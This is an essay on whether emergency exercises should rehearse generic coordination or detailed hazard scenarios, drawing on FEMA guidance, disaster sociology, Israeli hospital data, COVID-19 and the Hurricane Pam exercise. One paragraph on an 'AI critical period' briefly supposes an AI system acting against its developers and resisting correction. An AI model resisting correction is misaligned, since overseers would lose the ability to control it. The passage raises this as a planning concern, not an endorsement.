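# All-Hazards and Scenario-Specific Exercises for Threats of Unknown Form

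## What emergency exercises are and what planners disagree about

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal for a disaster. Fire services, hospitals, city governments and ministries hold exercises to practise their response and find mistakes in their plans before a real emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster preparedness and relief for the US government, sets out the usual American method in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The document defines an exercise as an event or activity, either discussed or acted out, that develops, assesses or validates an organisation's plans, procedures and capabilities. A capability is the ability to carry out a particular function to a set target, such as sheltering 2,000 people for three days.

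Planners disagree about what to rehearse. Some want responders to practise tasks common to nearly all emergencies, such as warning the public and settling who is in command. Others want them to rehearse a specific scenario in detail, including its technical problems. The choice is hardest when nobody knows what form the next threat will take, because a detailed rehearsal may prepare responders for the wrong event, while a general one may leave them without skills they need for the real one.

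### The main types

Officials in a river city who want to prepare for a flood could begin with a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants talk through their decisions as a described event unfolds. A facilitator tells the fire chief, a hospital manager, the head of the water utility and the mayor's press officer that the river will top the levee at six the next morning. The group then discusses questions such as who orders the evacuation and which roads the buses take. In a basic tabletop, according to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, the scenario stays fixed. In a more advanced one, participants receive scripted messages that change it, such as news that the main bridge has closed or a nursing home has lost power. Planners call each of these messages an inject.

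FEMA also counts seminars, workshops and games as exercises that run on discussion. The remaining types involve action in real time.

| Type | What participants do | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | Carry out a single function, usually within one organisation, against a set standard | The duty officer sends a test flood warning while an observer times it |
| Functional exercise | Run the response from their command posts in real time, usually without moving people or equipment | Staff in the city's operations centre take calls from people playing hospitals and police; no bus leaves the depot |
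| Full-scale exercise | Deploy people and equipment from several organisations as they would in a real incident | Crews launch boats, and volunteers playing evacuees fill a school gymnasium |

In larger exercises, controllers work from a timeline of injects and the actions each should prompt. They may hold extra injects in reserve in case participants fail to act. FEMA notes that controllers typically use this timeline to keep participants' activity within predefined boundaries. This makes sense for an expensive exercise with fixed objectives, but it also means that controllers steer play back to the script when it drifts, which nobody does in a real flood.

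When the exercise ends, participants hold a quick debriefing called a hotwash. The evaluators then write an after-action report on strengths and weaknesses and attach an improvement plan listing what the city should fix. If the test warning took forty minutes because only one person knew the password, the report records the delay and its cause, and the plan assigns someone to train a second person.

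### What organisers want from an exercise

Organisers hold exercises for several reasons at once, and the reasons can conflict. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) lists planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. For the river city, the practical aims are to teach people their tasks, test whether the flood plan works, find what it leaves out, and introduce officials to colleagues they would otherwise first meet in a crisis.

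Suppose the duty officer cannot find the contract for emergency pumps. A trainer would pause the exercise and show her where it is, but an evaluator would have to let her search, because the delay is what he is there to measure. Jackson and McKay point out that training exercises and evaluations can even need different kinds of realism.

The evidence is also uneven across these aims. For training, organisers can show that participants' knowledge changed by testing them before and after. Evaluation is harder. Jackson and McKay observe that completing an exercise demonstrates something about preparedness, but it is not always clear what or how much. Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues found in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2010) that public health exercises improved participants' understanding of their roles and strengthened coordination between agencies. The exercises also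 exposed recurring gaps, including unclear leadership, weak communication of risk to the public and poor planning for a surge of patients. These results are useful, but they cover only what happened in and around the exercises. Whether the same people would then do better in an actual epidemic is harder to study.

### Two approaches, and the scenario that both of them need

The all-hazards approach prepares the functions that most emergencies require, whatever the cause. The standard examples are warning, command and public information. Many of these functions meet needs that the response itself creates, such as keeping dozens of organisations informed about what the others are doing. A scenario-specific exercise rehearses the response to one described event, with its own technical tasks, resources and timeline. For a chemical leak, the tasks might include identifying the substance, choosing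 protective suits and washing down casualties in the right order.

An all-hazards exercise must have a scenario. A team can write a plan for "any emergency" without naming a cause, but participants in an exercise need something to respond to. As soon as the facilitator says that water is rising or that patients are arriving with burns, the exercise has a hazard. Planners who favour the all-hazards approach therefore still write scenarios, but they disagree with their opponents about how much the details matter, what evaluators should score, and how many different scenarios an organisation should work through.

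FEMA's method leans toward treating the scenario as a means. Planners first settle the scope and objectives, then select a scenario that lets them assess those objectives. HSEEP's model objective asks the staff of a fictional Central City to issue a public alert about a hazardous-materials spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. If the spill were a failing dam, the objective would hardly change, since the evaluator would still time an alert. But an objective such as decontaminating forty people within an hour makes no sense without the chemical. Two exercises with identical scenarios can therefore train and measure different things.

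The hazard still matters in FEMA's method, however. Its planners draw scenarios from local risk assessments and include the technical details needed to depict events accurately. FEMA recommends a series of exercises that grow more complex around common priorities, but the whole series can use a single hazard, so an organisation could follow the method faithfully and still spend ten years rehearsing increasingly difficult floods. A city that practised the same 15-minute alert for a flood, a gas explosion and a contaminated reservoir would learn more about how well that skill transfers between hazards.

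Jackson and McKay propose a way to learn more from exercises about incidents unlike the scenario. They borrow a method from engineering, in which analysts list everything that could break in a system, estimate how likely each failure is, and work out how much it would reduce performance. They aim to estimate response reliability, which they define as the probability that a response system will deliver a specific level of capability at a future incident. In their example, an area plans to feed 1,000 evacuees for a week. Poor coordination between aid organisations cuts that number by 10 per cent, to 900. Several failures in the same incident might cut it to 600.

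The method helps to separate general failures from those that depend on the scenario. Aid organisations can fail to coordinate in any disaster, so an evaluator who sees this happen in a flood exercise learns something about earthquakes too. The loss of a food warehouse depends far more on where the water goes. But the calculation needs a probability for each failure, which analysts take from past data or expert judgement. They have both for a familiar flood but only judgement for a threat that has never occurred, and in that case they may not think of the most important failure.

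A single organisation can also take one approach to planning and the other to exercises. The river city might have an all-hazards plan, with one chapter on warning and another on shelter, but rehearse it only against floods. Its staff might then not notice which parts of the plan depend on flood conditions. Conversely, a city with separate plans for floods, fires and epidemics could run generic alert drills that serve all three. Evidence for all-hazards planning therefore does not necessarily show how exercises should be run.

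### How American policy moved between the two

Since the Cold War, the United States has alternated between preparing broadly and preparing for particular threats. The arguments were mostly about missions and budgets, but these affect what local agencies rehearse, because grants and federal priorities influence which exercises they choose.

Civil defence officials first concentrated on nuclear attack. In the late 1960s the federal Office of Civil Defense commissioned the Disaster Research Center, a university research group, to study how well American communities could prepare for and respond to disasters. Quarantelli (1988), one of its researchers, recalled in *Local Emergency Management Agencies* that many local civil defence offices had little faith in their own wartime mission, and that other emergency services often did not take them seriously. The more viable offices had a strong interest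 in natural disasters. The researchers suggested putting natural disasters first, reasoning that this might also improve readiness for war. At a Pentagon briefing, the director of civil defence told Quarantelli that the wartime mission had priority.

Quarantelli later presented this finding as support for an all-hazards approach "before it became a slogan". The researchers had seen that local officials would work seriously on floods and tornadoes but not on nuclear war. They had not measured the spill-over, though it was a reasonable guess.

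FEMA turned the idea into a system in the 1980s with a guide, *Integrated emergency management system, process overview* (1983). Ferber (1985), in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Use of Civil Defense Funds*, described the system to Congress on behalf of its audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Basic capabilities such as communications, transport and shelter would serve every disaster, and FEMA would add special capabilities for certain types, so planners did not have to choose one approach alone. Civil defence money, which made up 24 per cent of FEMA's appropriation in fiscal year 1985, already paid the whole cost of running emergency operating centres that officials used in all emergencies.

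Quarantelli's group returned to local agencies in the same decade. They found the agencies noticeably more prepared than before, but those managing actual disasters ran into the same kinds of problems as twenty years earlier. Quarantelli concluded that good preparedness is necessary but not sufficient for managing a disaster well. He also judged that the breadth of an agency's planning mattered more than the agency's place in local government. This gives the all-hazards side only limited support, because "breadth" in his study included links with other organisations and attention to every phase of an emergency, as well as the range of hazards.

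Congress wrote the broader mission into law on 5 October 1994. It repealed the civil defence provisions in the statutes on war and national defence and put similar ones into disaster relief law. The federal government now had to provide direction and assistance so that a preparedness system "exists for all hazards" (*1994 US Code*, 1994). *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* later argued that under James Lee Witt, FEMA's director for most of the 1990s, "all hazards" came to mean natural disasters, and that Witt dismantled the agency's civil defence and mobilisation work.

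After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government focused more on terrorism. Over the next four years, the new Department of Homeland Security awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion to improve their capabilities, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005). In the same period, officials drew up the National Planning Scenarios, a standard set of imagined attacks and disasters. President George W. Bush had told the department in two 2003 directives to help first responders prepare for all hazards, but Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) dates the department's move to all-hazards preparedness to 2005, after responders complained. Hurricane Katrina greatly strengthened their complaint when it struck the Gulf Coast that August, almost two years after the president's instruction. Another presidential directive on national preparedness followed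 on 30 March 2011.

President Donald Trump has since pushed the other way. In an executive order of 18 March 2025, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, he called for a review of preparedness policies, including the 2011 directive, in order to "move away from an all-hazards approach". He asked for a "risk-informed approach" to critical infrastructure instead, and ordered a National Risk Register to quantify natural and malign risks. FEMA already told planners to set exercise priorities by risk, so the contrast is less sharp than the order's wording suggests. In September 2026 FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property ..." (quoted in Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). His definition mentions no particular hazard,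 and coordination is the function that advocates of all-hazards preparedness have always put first.

### The AI critical period

A risk register works best for hazards with a record. Hydrologists can estimate how often a river will top its levee because they have decades of gauge readings. No comparable record exists for the AI critical period, the time just before and during the arrival of transformative AI, when a few decisions may have large and lasting effects. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on something like the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about when the period will come, how long it will last and whether people will recognise it while they are in it. The dangers also differ in kind. An AI system might act against its developers' intentions and resist correction, a criminal group might use one to build a weapon, a government might steal a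 rival's most capable model, or a small faction might use AI to seize power. Each would involve different people and leave them different amounts of time to respond. No past case shows which is most likely, or whether several would arrive together. Anyone planning an exercise for the period must still write a scenario, knowing that the details will probably be wrong.

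## Generic coordination: the tasks that different emergencies share

The main argument for rehearsing general skills comes from sociologists who visited American towns after disasters in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) drew on the Disaster Research Center's studies of more than 100 such disasters and concluded that a town's effort to cope often caused as much trouble as the flood or explosion itself.

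Dynes and colleagues use the term "agent-generated demands" for the tasks that the hazard creates, such as digging people out of collapsed buildings after an earthquake. Response-generated demands are the tasks that the response creates, such as keeping track of everyone who has come to help.

### The argument for preparing coordination first

Quarantelli developed the argument further in later papers. It has three premises and a conclusion:

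1. Emergencies create both agent-generated and response-generated demands.
2. Response-generated demands recur whatever the hazard, while agent-generated demands vary.
3. Response-generated demands cause many of the failures.
4. Planners should therefore prepare for response-generated demands first.

Few planners would dispute that both kinds of demand exist, but it is a stronger claim that response-generated demands recur from one disaster to the next. Quarantelli (1994) argued in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* that all disasters share these demands because organisations create them by responding together. For example, someone has to divide the work between fire crews at both a flood and a chemical spill.

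Quarantelli (1982) argued in *Human Resources and Organizational Behaviors in Community Disasters* that victims usually cope fairly well with what the hazard does to them, and that neighbours start searching the rubble before any official arrives. He found that the efforts of the organisations that come to help usually create more problems than the hazard does. Callers jam the police switchboard until messages can hardly get in or out. Senior officials work for days without sleep, and when they collapse, their replacements lack vital information because nobody wrote it down. An emergency office that knows the limits of the danger zone tells the public only to evacuate a certain neighbourhood, so residents have to guess where they will be safe. All of these failures could happen in a flood, a fire or a gas leak.

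This judgement came from fieldwork rather than a count of failures, and most of the disasters behind it were fairly small. Dynes and colleagues told planners that a single major American disaster was very unlikely to kill more than 100 people, and that imagining 10,000 casualties would only discourage them from planning. In a disaster that kills 100 people or fewer, rescuers usually have enough people and equipment, and the difficulty is using them well. If a hazard injures tens of thousands, a shortage of hospital beds may matter much more than confusion about who allocates them.

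The conclusion also depends on practice improving coordination, which the list does not address. Even if coordination is the most common problem in disasters, it would be a poor use of an exercise if exercises do little to fix it. Quarantelli thought that planning could reduce the problems between organisations but not remove them, and that overall coordination was practically impossible in a large disaster. He also thought that a response can be fairly effective without much coordination, although less efficient. He later found that better-prepared local agencies still ran into the same kinds of problems as twenty years earlier, which is another reason to doubt that practice improves coordination.

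### An earthquake, an epidemic and a cyberattack

Suppose one region suffers an earthquake, an epidemic of a new respiratory disease and a cyberattack that shuts down its hospitals' computers, each in a different year. Dynes and colleagues wrote mainly about natural disasters, but a planner can apply their eight agent-generated demands to all three events.

| Agent-generated demand | Earthquake | Epidemic | Cyberattack on hospitals | Overlap |
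|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warn of aftershocks | Detect unusual cases and explain how the disease spreads | Tell other hospitals how the attackers got in | Partial: the messages are similar, the detection is not |
| Preparations before impact | Almost no time for any | Stock masks and open isolation wards | Disconnect healthy networks and print patient lists | Small |
| Search and rescue | Dig people out of buildings | None | None | None |
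| Care of the injured and dead | Treat crushed limbs and identify bodies | Support patients' breathing, often for weeks | Move patients to hospitals with working records | Partial: all three put pressure on beds |
| Welfare | Feed and shelter the homeless | Feed people who are isolating at home | Little | Partial |
| Restoring essential services | Repair water mains and power lines | Cover for sick workers | Rebuild computers from backups | Small |
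| Protection against continuing threat | Put out fires and close unsafe buildings | Slow the spread of infection | Remove attackers who are still in the network | Small |
| Community order | Direct traffic and guard damaged streets | Enforce limits on gatherings | Little | Small |

The hazards have more in common here than one would expect from the argument. The earthquake and the epidemic both fill hospitals and leave people in need of food. Quarantelli allowed for this by adopting a list of six "generic functions" from the disaster researcher Ronald Perry: warning, evacuation, shelter, emergency medical care, search and rescue, and protection of property. He thought nearly all disasters would involve all six, except sudden ones that allow no warning. But the list fits sudden physical disasters best, since neither the epidemic nor the cyberattack calls for search and rescue, and evacuating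 the city wouldn't help in either.

The five response-generated demands overlap more.

| Response-generated demand | Earthquake | Epidemic | Cyberattack on hospitals | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Report which roads are open | Report cases and free beds | Report which systems work, perhaps by telephone | Keeping one shared record and sending it to everyone who needs it |
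| Continuing assessment | Map the damage | Estimate how fast the disease is spreading | List the infected machines | Updating the picture and marking what is uncertain |
| Mobilising people and resources | Find diggers and surgeons | Find nurses and ventilators for months | Find security engineers and extra clerks | Tracking requests, but not the supplies themselves |
| Coordination | Fire services, engineers, hospitals | Laboratories, schools, employers | Hospitals, software suppliers, police | Dividing tasks between organisations |
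| Control and authority | Who may close a bridge? | Who may close the schools? | Who may shut down a hospital's network? | Finding out quickly who can decide |

A team that learned in earthquake exercises to keep one shared record and brief every organisation twice a day could do the same in the epidemic, but it would have to brief different organisations. Officials who had met the region's structural engineers at ten exercises might not know anyone at the public health laboratory. An organiser who wants to prepare people for any emergency therefore has to vary who is invited, which usually means varying the scenario.

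The cyberattack also involves an opponent. Sharing information widely helps after an earthquake, but attackers who can read the hospital's email may learn what the responders plan to do. Dynes and colleagues left riots out of their report because they thought emergencies involving conflict differed in important ways from natural disasters. Quarantelli excluded wars and civil disturbances in 1982. Their fieldwork is therefore weaker evidence about deliberate attacks.

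### Quarantelli's criteria for planning and managing

In 1994 Quarantelli condensed about four decades of disaster research into two lists, one for judging preparations and one for judging how officials manage a disaster. Items in the same row below do not correspond to each other.

| | Good planning | Good managing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats planning as a continuing process, not a document | Distinguishes agent-generated from response-generated demands |
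| 2 | Recognises that disasters differ in kind from everyday emergencies | Carries out generic functions adequately |
| 3 | Is generic rather than specific to one hazard | Mobilises people and resources effectively |
| 4 | Relies on coordination between organisations, not command and control | Delegates tasks and divides labour properly |
| 5 | Concentrates on general principles, not details | Processes information adequately |
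| 6 | Rests on what is likely to happen | Makes decisions properly |
| 7 | Links levels of government and local organisations | Develops overall coordination |
| 8 | Anticipates problems and possible solutions | Combines improvised groups with established ones |
| 9 | Uses social science, not myths about panic and looting | Gives the news media appropriate information |
| 10 | Recognises that planning and managing are separate processes | Runs an effective emergency operations centre |

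Quarantelli defended generic planning mainly by pointing to human behaviour. He wrote that the same things persuade people to believe a warning and leave, whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. Hospitals tend to treat the less seriously injured first, whatever injured them. He thought disasters differ in ways that matter for planning, and he focused on how much warning people get, how quickly the event arrives, how long it lasts and how far it spreads. An earthquake and an explosion both strike without warning, so they raise some of the same problems. Two chemical accidents may have little in common if one is an explosion and the other slowly pollutes a river. On this view, planners who want to know whether a flood exercise will help with another hazard should compare the timing and spread of the two events before comparing their causes.

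Quarantelli also disagreed with many planners about which general skills to practise. All-hazards exercises often include settling who is in command, but he thought this was usually the wrong question, because a disaster draws in too many independent organisations for any one of them to control. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at a large fire in 1990, and his own centre once found 68 fire departments at a single disaster. He wanted organisations to agree on how to share tasks, and he criticised the Incident Command System, a standard command structure that American emergency services were then adopting. Planners who favour generic exercises can therefore still rehearse opposite habits, and if one of those habits is wrong, staff will carry it into every kind of emergency.

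Responders can also learn the wrong habits from everyday work. Fire crews learn to reach a burning building as fast as possible. Quarantelli wrote that when a fire involves unidentified chemicals, they should hold back until they know what they are facing, because rushing in can turn a small accident into a large one. He made a similar point about ambulance crews, who normally take each patient quickly to hospital but, with hundreds of casualties, need to sort patients by urgency and spread them across several hospitals.

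His advice on emergency operations centres, where organisations meet to coordinate, suggests that it would be useful to rehearse requests for resources. The people in a centre matter more than the building, as New York's officials found when they had to improvise a new one in September 2001. Organisations often send junior staff who know little about their employer's resources and cannot commit them. A tabletop exercise could expose this problem in an afternoon, using any scenario in which the facilitator asks for a specific resource, such as fifty buses.

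Quarantelli's criterion that plans should rest on what is likely to happen is harder to apply to unfamiliar threats. He partly meant that planners should expect people to behave as they usually do. He also told planners to look forward rather than prepare for the last disaster, and in 1994 he named computer operations and biotechnology as sources of new disasters. But he offered no way to judge how likely such disasters were.

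Quarantelli expected the quality of preparations to correlate only partially with the quality of the response, even when all ten planning criteria were met. This makes the all-hazards approach hard to test, because researchers can inspect preparations at any time but can seldom compare responses.

### Preparedness in Israel's hospitals

Direct evidence was scarce for a long time. *A health system approach to all-hazards disaster management* (Bayntun, 2012) reviewed 143 documents on disaster management published between 2000 and 2011 and found none that evaluated an approach covering a whole health system.

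*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) examined whether hospitals that were ready for one kind of emergency were also ready for others. The study covered Israel's 24 acute-care hospitals and their readiness for chemical events, mass-casualty events such as bombings, and biological events such as pandemics or an anthrax attack. Israel's health ministry already required an all-hazards approach. Hospitals prepared first for mass casualties and kept the same reception areas and staff posts for other emergencies where they could, adding decontamination for chemicals and isolation for infections.

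The researchers used a checklist of 490 items. Of these, 239 applied to every scenario, 67 only to mass-casualty events, 78 only to chemical events and 106 only to biological ones. A panel of 229 experts had rated the items, and the researchers kept those on which more than 60 per cent agreed. The items fell into four categories:

- **Standard operating procedures**, the hospital's written instructions. One item asked whether the biological procedure covered infectious waste.
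- **Training and drills.** One item required 70 per cent of emergency department staff to have taken part in chemical training.
- **Staff knowledge.** One item tested whether the nurse in charge could use the public address system.
- **Infrastructure and equipment.** One item required at least 15 protective masks within immediate reach in the emergency department.

Sixteen assessors from the health ministry and the military's Home Front Command read each hospital's procedures and then visited the hospital. At least two of them scored each component independently, and they agreed more than 95 per cent of the time. The assessors also interviewed about thirty doctors and nurses in each hospital, using 56 questions. The most important items made up 60 per cent of the total score. Hospitals' scores ranged from 32 to 100.

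Adini and colleagues then compared how the hospitals ranked on each scenario, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Readiness for mass-casualty events correlated with readiness for chemical events at 0.548 and for biological events at 0.541. Chemical and biological readiness correlated at 0.458. Hospitals that did well on one scenario tended to do well on the others, but with many exceptions. Squaring the correlations suggests that a hospital's rank on one scenario accounts for roughly 21 to 30 per cent of the variation in its rank on another.

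A hospital's score for training and drills on any one scenario correlated with its readiness for the other two, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.57. Staff knowledge of mass-casualty events correlated with readiness for all three scenarios, but staff knowledge of chemical events correlated with readiness for none of them, not even chemical events. Chemical equipment correlated strongly with chemical readiness (0.749) and with nothing else. Quarantelli would have predicted the equipment result, since a decontamination shower meets a demand that only some hazards create.

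The oddest result was that written procedures for mass-casualty events correlated with readiness for chemical events but not for mass-casualty events. The researchers suggested that experienced staff rely less on written instructions in a familiar emergency. The result could also be due to chance, because they calculated 36 of these correlations from only 24 hospitals, and about two would pass the usual statistical test even if nothing were related.

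Adini and colleagues concluded that procedures, training and drills improve preparedness across different emergencies, but their data cannot establish this. A director who cares about emergencies will probably arrange good drills for both bombings and anthrax, even if staff learn nothing about anthrax from the bombing drills. The researchers acknowledge strong leadership as a possible common cause. The scoring may also have produced some of the correlation between scenario scores. The researchers do not explain whether the 239 common items counted towards all three scores. If those items did, a hospital that failed them would automatically have scored lower on every scenario.

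The study also had no comparison group, because every hospital followed the ministry's all-hazards policy. It therefore could not show whether hospitals with separate plans would have done worse. To test whether practice carries over, researchers could give extra bombing drills to randomly chosen hospitals and see whether they handled a chemical emergency better than the rest.

A readiness score also does not measure how well a hospital responds to an emergency. The assessors checked documents, courses, knowledge and equipment, but they did not watch the hospitals treat victims of all three kinds of event. In *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, the American health officials Marcozzi and Lurie (2012) welcomed the study as support for all-hazards planning, but described the science of preparedness as in its infancy. They wrote that nobody had convincingly linked preparations to fewer deaths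 and injuries, and hoped for a shorter list of measures that would show which preparations make a difference.

The study supports sharing training between scenarios more strongly than it supports abandoning separate plans. Adini and colleagues urged policymakers to discourage separate plans for each scenario, but their results on chemical equipment show that some preparations matter for one hazard and hardly at all for the others.

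### The top-hazards alternative

In *Top hazards approach*, Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg (2020) argue that the all-hazards approach artificially lumps together very different events and often fails to prepare the public well. They propose that planners rank hazards by local risk and prepare for each differently, starting with the highest. This would still save money, since a city would not prepare equally for everything.

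In their proposal, they partly dispute the premise that emergencies have enough in common, but they mainly dispute the conclusion that planners should put shared tasks first. Even if every disaster brings the same confusion over communications, a town that floods every other spring might save more lives by practising with boats and pumps. A defender of all-hazards planning can reply that the town will practise communications in its flood exercises anyway, and can have evaluators score that part.

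Like a risk register, the ranking works poorly for a threat that has never occurred, because planners can only guess where it belongs. They may also rank the right type of threat highly but prepare for the wrong version of it, as Britain did when it planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. The OECD advises governments that prepared plans can work well for familiar emergencies, but that unprecedented shocks also call for flexible partnerships between organisations and the ability to make sense of a complex situation. The top-hazards approach is therefore more persuasive for a town with a long flood record than for planners who don't know what is coming.

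Planners can also combine scenario-specific and generic preparation. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000* recommends that hospitals in the region prepare for extreme temperatures, floods and storms, the three main types of disaster there. It also recommends that they be ready to adapt quickly and use established networks in any disaster.

### What COVID-19 showed about the shared tasks

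Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) argue in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning* that a pandemic has little in common with other disasters and needs an entirely different way of planning. They say COVID-19 undermined the all-hazards approach in five areas: early warning, the medical response, reliance on international assistance, the choice of lead agency, and politicisation.

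The objections about early warning and medical care are the weakest, because both are agent-generated demands, which the argument for generic coordination already accepts will vary. Some parts of a warning system may still carry over from one hazard to another. According to *Learning from multi-hazard early warning systems to respond to pandemics*, warning systems for weather and climate hazards offer useful lessons for pandemics in communicating, analysing and monitoring risk. Since a river gauge cannot detect a virus, this carry-over is more plausible for the messages than for the instruments.

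International assistance is a more serious problem. After an earthquake, unharmed countries can send rescue teams and field hospitals, but in early 2020 most countries wanted the same masks and ventilators at the same time. Staff who had practised requesting help from neighbours would have learned a procedure that depended on those neighbours having supplies to spare. Mobilising resources is one of the five response-generated demands, and Quarantelli had assumed that in most disasters the necessary people and equipment were nearby. The critics are therefore disputing the premise that response-generated demands recur in the same form.

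A defender can answer that the original argument was never about pandemics. In 1982 Quarantelli limited his claims to sudden disasters with a definite centre, and excluded slower, more widespread crises, including some kinds of epidemics. In 1994 he also excluded catastrophes, which he thought needed somewhat different planning. But with these limits, "all-hazards" planning does not cover all hazards, and planners who rely on the name may expect too much.

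The choice of lead agency raises a similar difficulty. Health officials might lead in a pandemic, and fire or civil protection services in a flood, so practice under one leader may not prepare people to work under the other. Organisers can address this by changing the lead agency from one exercise to the next. Politicisation is harder to rehearse. Dynes and colleagues observed that communities in disasters tend to develop an "emergency consensus" about what matters most. Restrictions that last for months can wear away this consensus, which participants in a one-day exercise will not experience.

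It is also unclear whether countries had used the all-hazards approach before the pandemic. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of India, Japan and the Philippines, attributes shortages in evacuation centres to planning for one hazard at a time. When other disasters struck during the pandemic, the centres did not have enough tents, face masks, disinfectant or partitions to keep evacuees apart. A planner who had considered a cyclone and an epidemic together might have bought the partitions, but an organisation with an excellent generic command system could still have overlooked them.

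### Hazard-specific annexes

Defenders of all-hazards planning can also point out that they never proposed ignoring the differences between hazards. Dynes and colleagues suggested that planners fill in a separate chart for each class of hazard, listing all thirteen demands and recording what each involves, who will be responsible for it and how they will meet it. Quarantelli accepted special provisions within a general plan, such as instructions for decontaminating an area after a radiation leak. Planners usually put such material in an annex, a supplement to the main plan that deals with one hazard. More recently, *A narrative literature review to inform the development of a health threats preparedness framework in Ireland* concluded that countries need both all-hazards and hazard-specific measures.

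This answers the objection that the all-hazards approach forces every disaster into a single plan. But it makes the approach harder to test. If its defenders can blame every failure on a missing annex, no disaster could count against it. They need to say in advance which tasks the general plan should handle without an annex, so that an exercise or a real emergency can prove them wrong.

Dynes and colleagues give an example of why the annexes matter. They write that a community that has prepared only for hurricanes will have trouble adapting its plan to a flood, because evacuation, feeding and debris clearance all work differently. This is a good argument against preparing for a single hazard. But these tasks are mostly agent-generated demands, so practice in coordination alone would not have been enough either, and the community would also have needed to prepare for floods. When a threat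 is new and has no annex, responders have to work out its technical demands during the emergency, and good coordination can at least help them find the people who know how.

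## Scenario detail: what a specific script adds, and the case of Hurricane Katrina

Planners can work out many of a hazard's technical demands beforehand by describing one event in detail and following its consequences. The disaster researcher David Alexander argues for this in *Planning and Management of Complex Emergencies* (2008). He complains that planners often start from the resources they have and fit the problem to them, which leaves the plans vague about the emergency. Other planners assume that the next disaster will repeat the last one. He notes that in Florence a repeat of the 1966 flood might do more harm than the original despite better protection, partly because of the 10,000 vehicles in the city centre.

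### How a scenario produces tasks

Alexander wants planners to ask what would happen if a particular hazard struck, and to back their answer with scientific forecasts. He sums up the reasoning in a formula:

hazard × vulnerability × exposure = risk → impact

In a flood, the hazard is the depth and timing of the water. Exposure is the people and buildings in its path, and vulnerability is how easily the water harms them. The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. A deep flood across empty fields needs no rescue boats, because nobody is exposed. Once planners have estimated the impact, they can compare the resources it would require with those they have. Alexander regards narrowing the gap between the two, and using existing resources well, as the main aims of emergency planning.

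Officials in Louisiana worked this way in July 2004, when they planned for an imaginary hurricane called Pam that flooded New Orleans. The consulting firm that ran the exercise collected their work in a draft, IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004). In the chapter on water and ice, they got from the storm to a shortage in five steps:

1. The event gives a number of people. After the storm, about 1.1 million people need water and ice.
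2. The number of people gives quantities. Each person needs at least 1.3 gallons of water and 5 pounds of ice a day. The participants put the daily totals at 1.53 million gallons and 5.5 million pounds. (The water figure is about 7 per cent higher than the multiplication gives, and the draft does not explain why.)
3. The quantities give tasks. Someone has to load, fuel, direct and unload 306 trucks of water and 138 trucks of ice every day.
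4. The tasks need owners and legal powers. The state chooses staging areas, the parishes (Louisiana's counties) choose distribution points, and contractors for the Army Corps of Engineers drive the trucks. The parishes also have to order everyone out of the worst-hit area, where deliveries could not sustain them.
5. Comparing needs with supplies exposes the gap. The Corps's contractor could deliver at most 625,000 gallons of water in the first 24 hours, well under half of what people would need. The participants therefore proposed parking a full day's supply at Camp Beauregard, a military base in central Louisiana, before the storm arrived.

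Alexander sees this as compatible with all-hazards planning. He thinks the best plans are generic but based on carefully researched scenarios, with enough flexibility for surprises.

### What a generic exercise would have missed

A generic exercise could also have included a power cut. Participants would have practised reporting which hospitals had lost electricity, agreeing which should get generators first, and sending the request to FEMA. They probably would not have noticed that most emergency generators in the area were on the ground floor, where the flood would disable them.

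The participants in the Pam exercise noticed this and then found a second problem. FEMA planned to bring in 150 generators before landfall, but the Corps's crews could connect only 10 to 25 a day. At that rate, the last generator would start running six to fifteen days after the crews began. Hiring more crews would take about a week. The participants also saw that mortuaries might need the refrigerated trucks meant to carry ice, a conflict that would not arise in an exercise with ten deaths.

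Finding other gaps did not require so much detail. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, Joseph Matthews, the head of New Orleans's emergency office, said the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's report on Hurricane Katrina. Any exercise in which someone asked for a bus with a driver could have exposed the shortage of drivers.

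The detailed scenario was more useful for working out how many buses the city would need, but the estimates varied widely. In the 2004 draft, participants estimated that 400 buses could carry 100,000 rescued people a day if each made five round trips. A year later they asked for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers. A FEMA transport supervisor suggested 5,000 buses a day for 75,000 people. That is 15 people per bus per day, compared with 250 in the 2004 draft. A detailed scenario can therefore produce a precise number that is wrong by a factor of ten because someone guessed how quickly buses could move through a flooded region.

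### The Hurricane Pam exercise

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans and turned away at the last moment. Much of the city lies below sea level, and its levees would trap any water that came over them. Louisiana's emergency planners asked FEMA in August 2000 to pay for a plan. FEMA did not respond at first. It hired a contractor in 2001, but the work was interrupted by shortages of money and staff. In March 2004 FEMA approved funds that the planners had to spend by the end of September.

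Planners usually write a plan, train people to use it and then test it in an exercise. Madhu Beriwal (2006), the president of IEM, estimated in her Senate testimony, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, that this takes two and a half to four and a half years. The Louisiana planners had a few weeks, so they reversed the order and used an exercise to write the plan. IEM had 53 days to prepare the exercise. FEMA had chosen 25 disaster scenarios according to risk and started with the Louisiana one.

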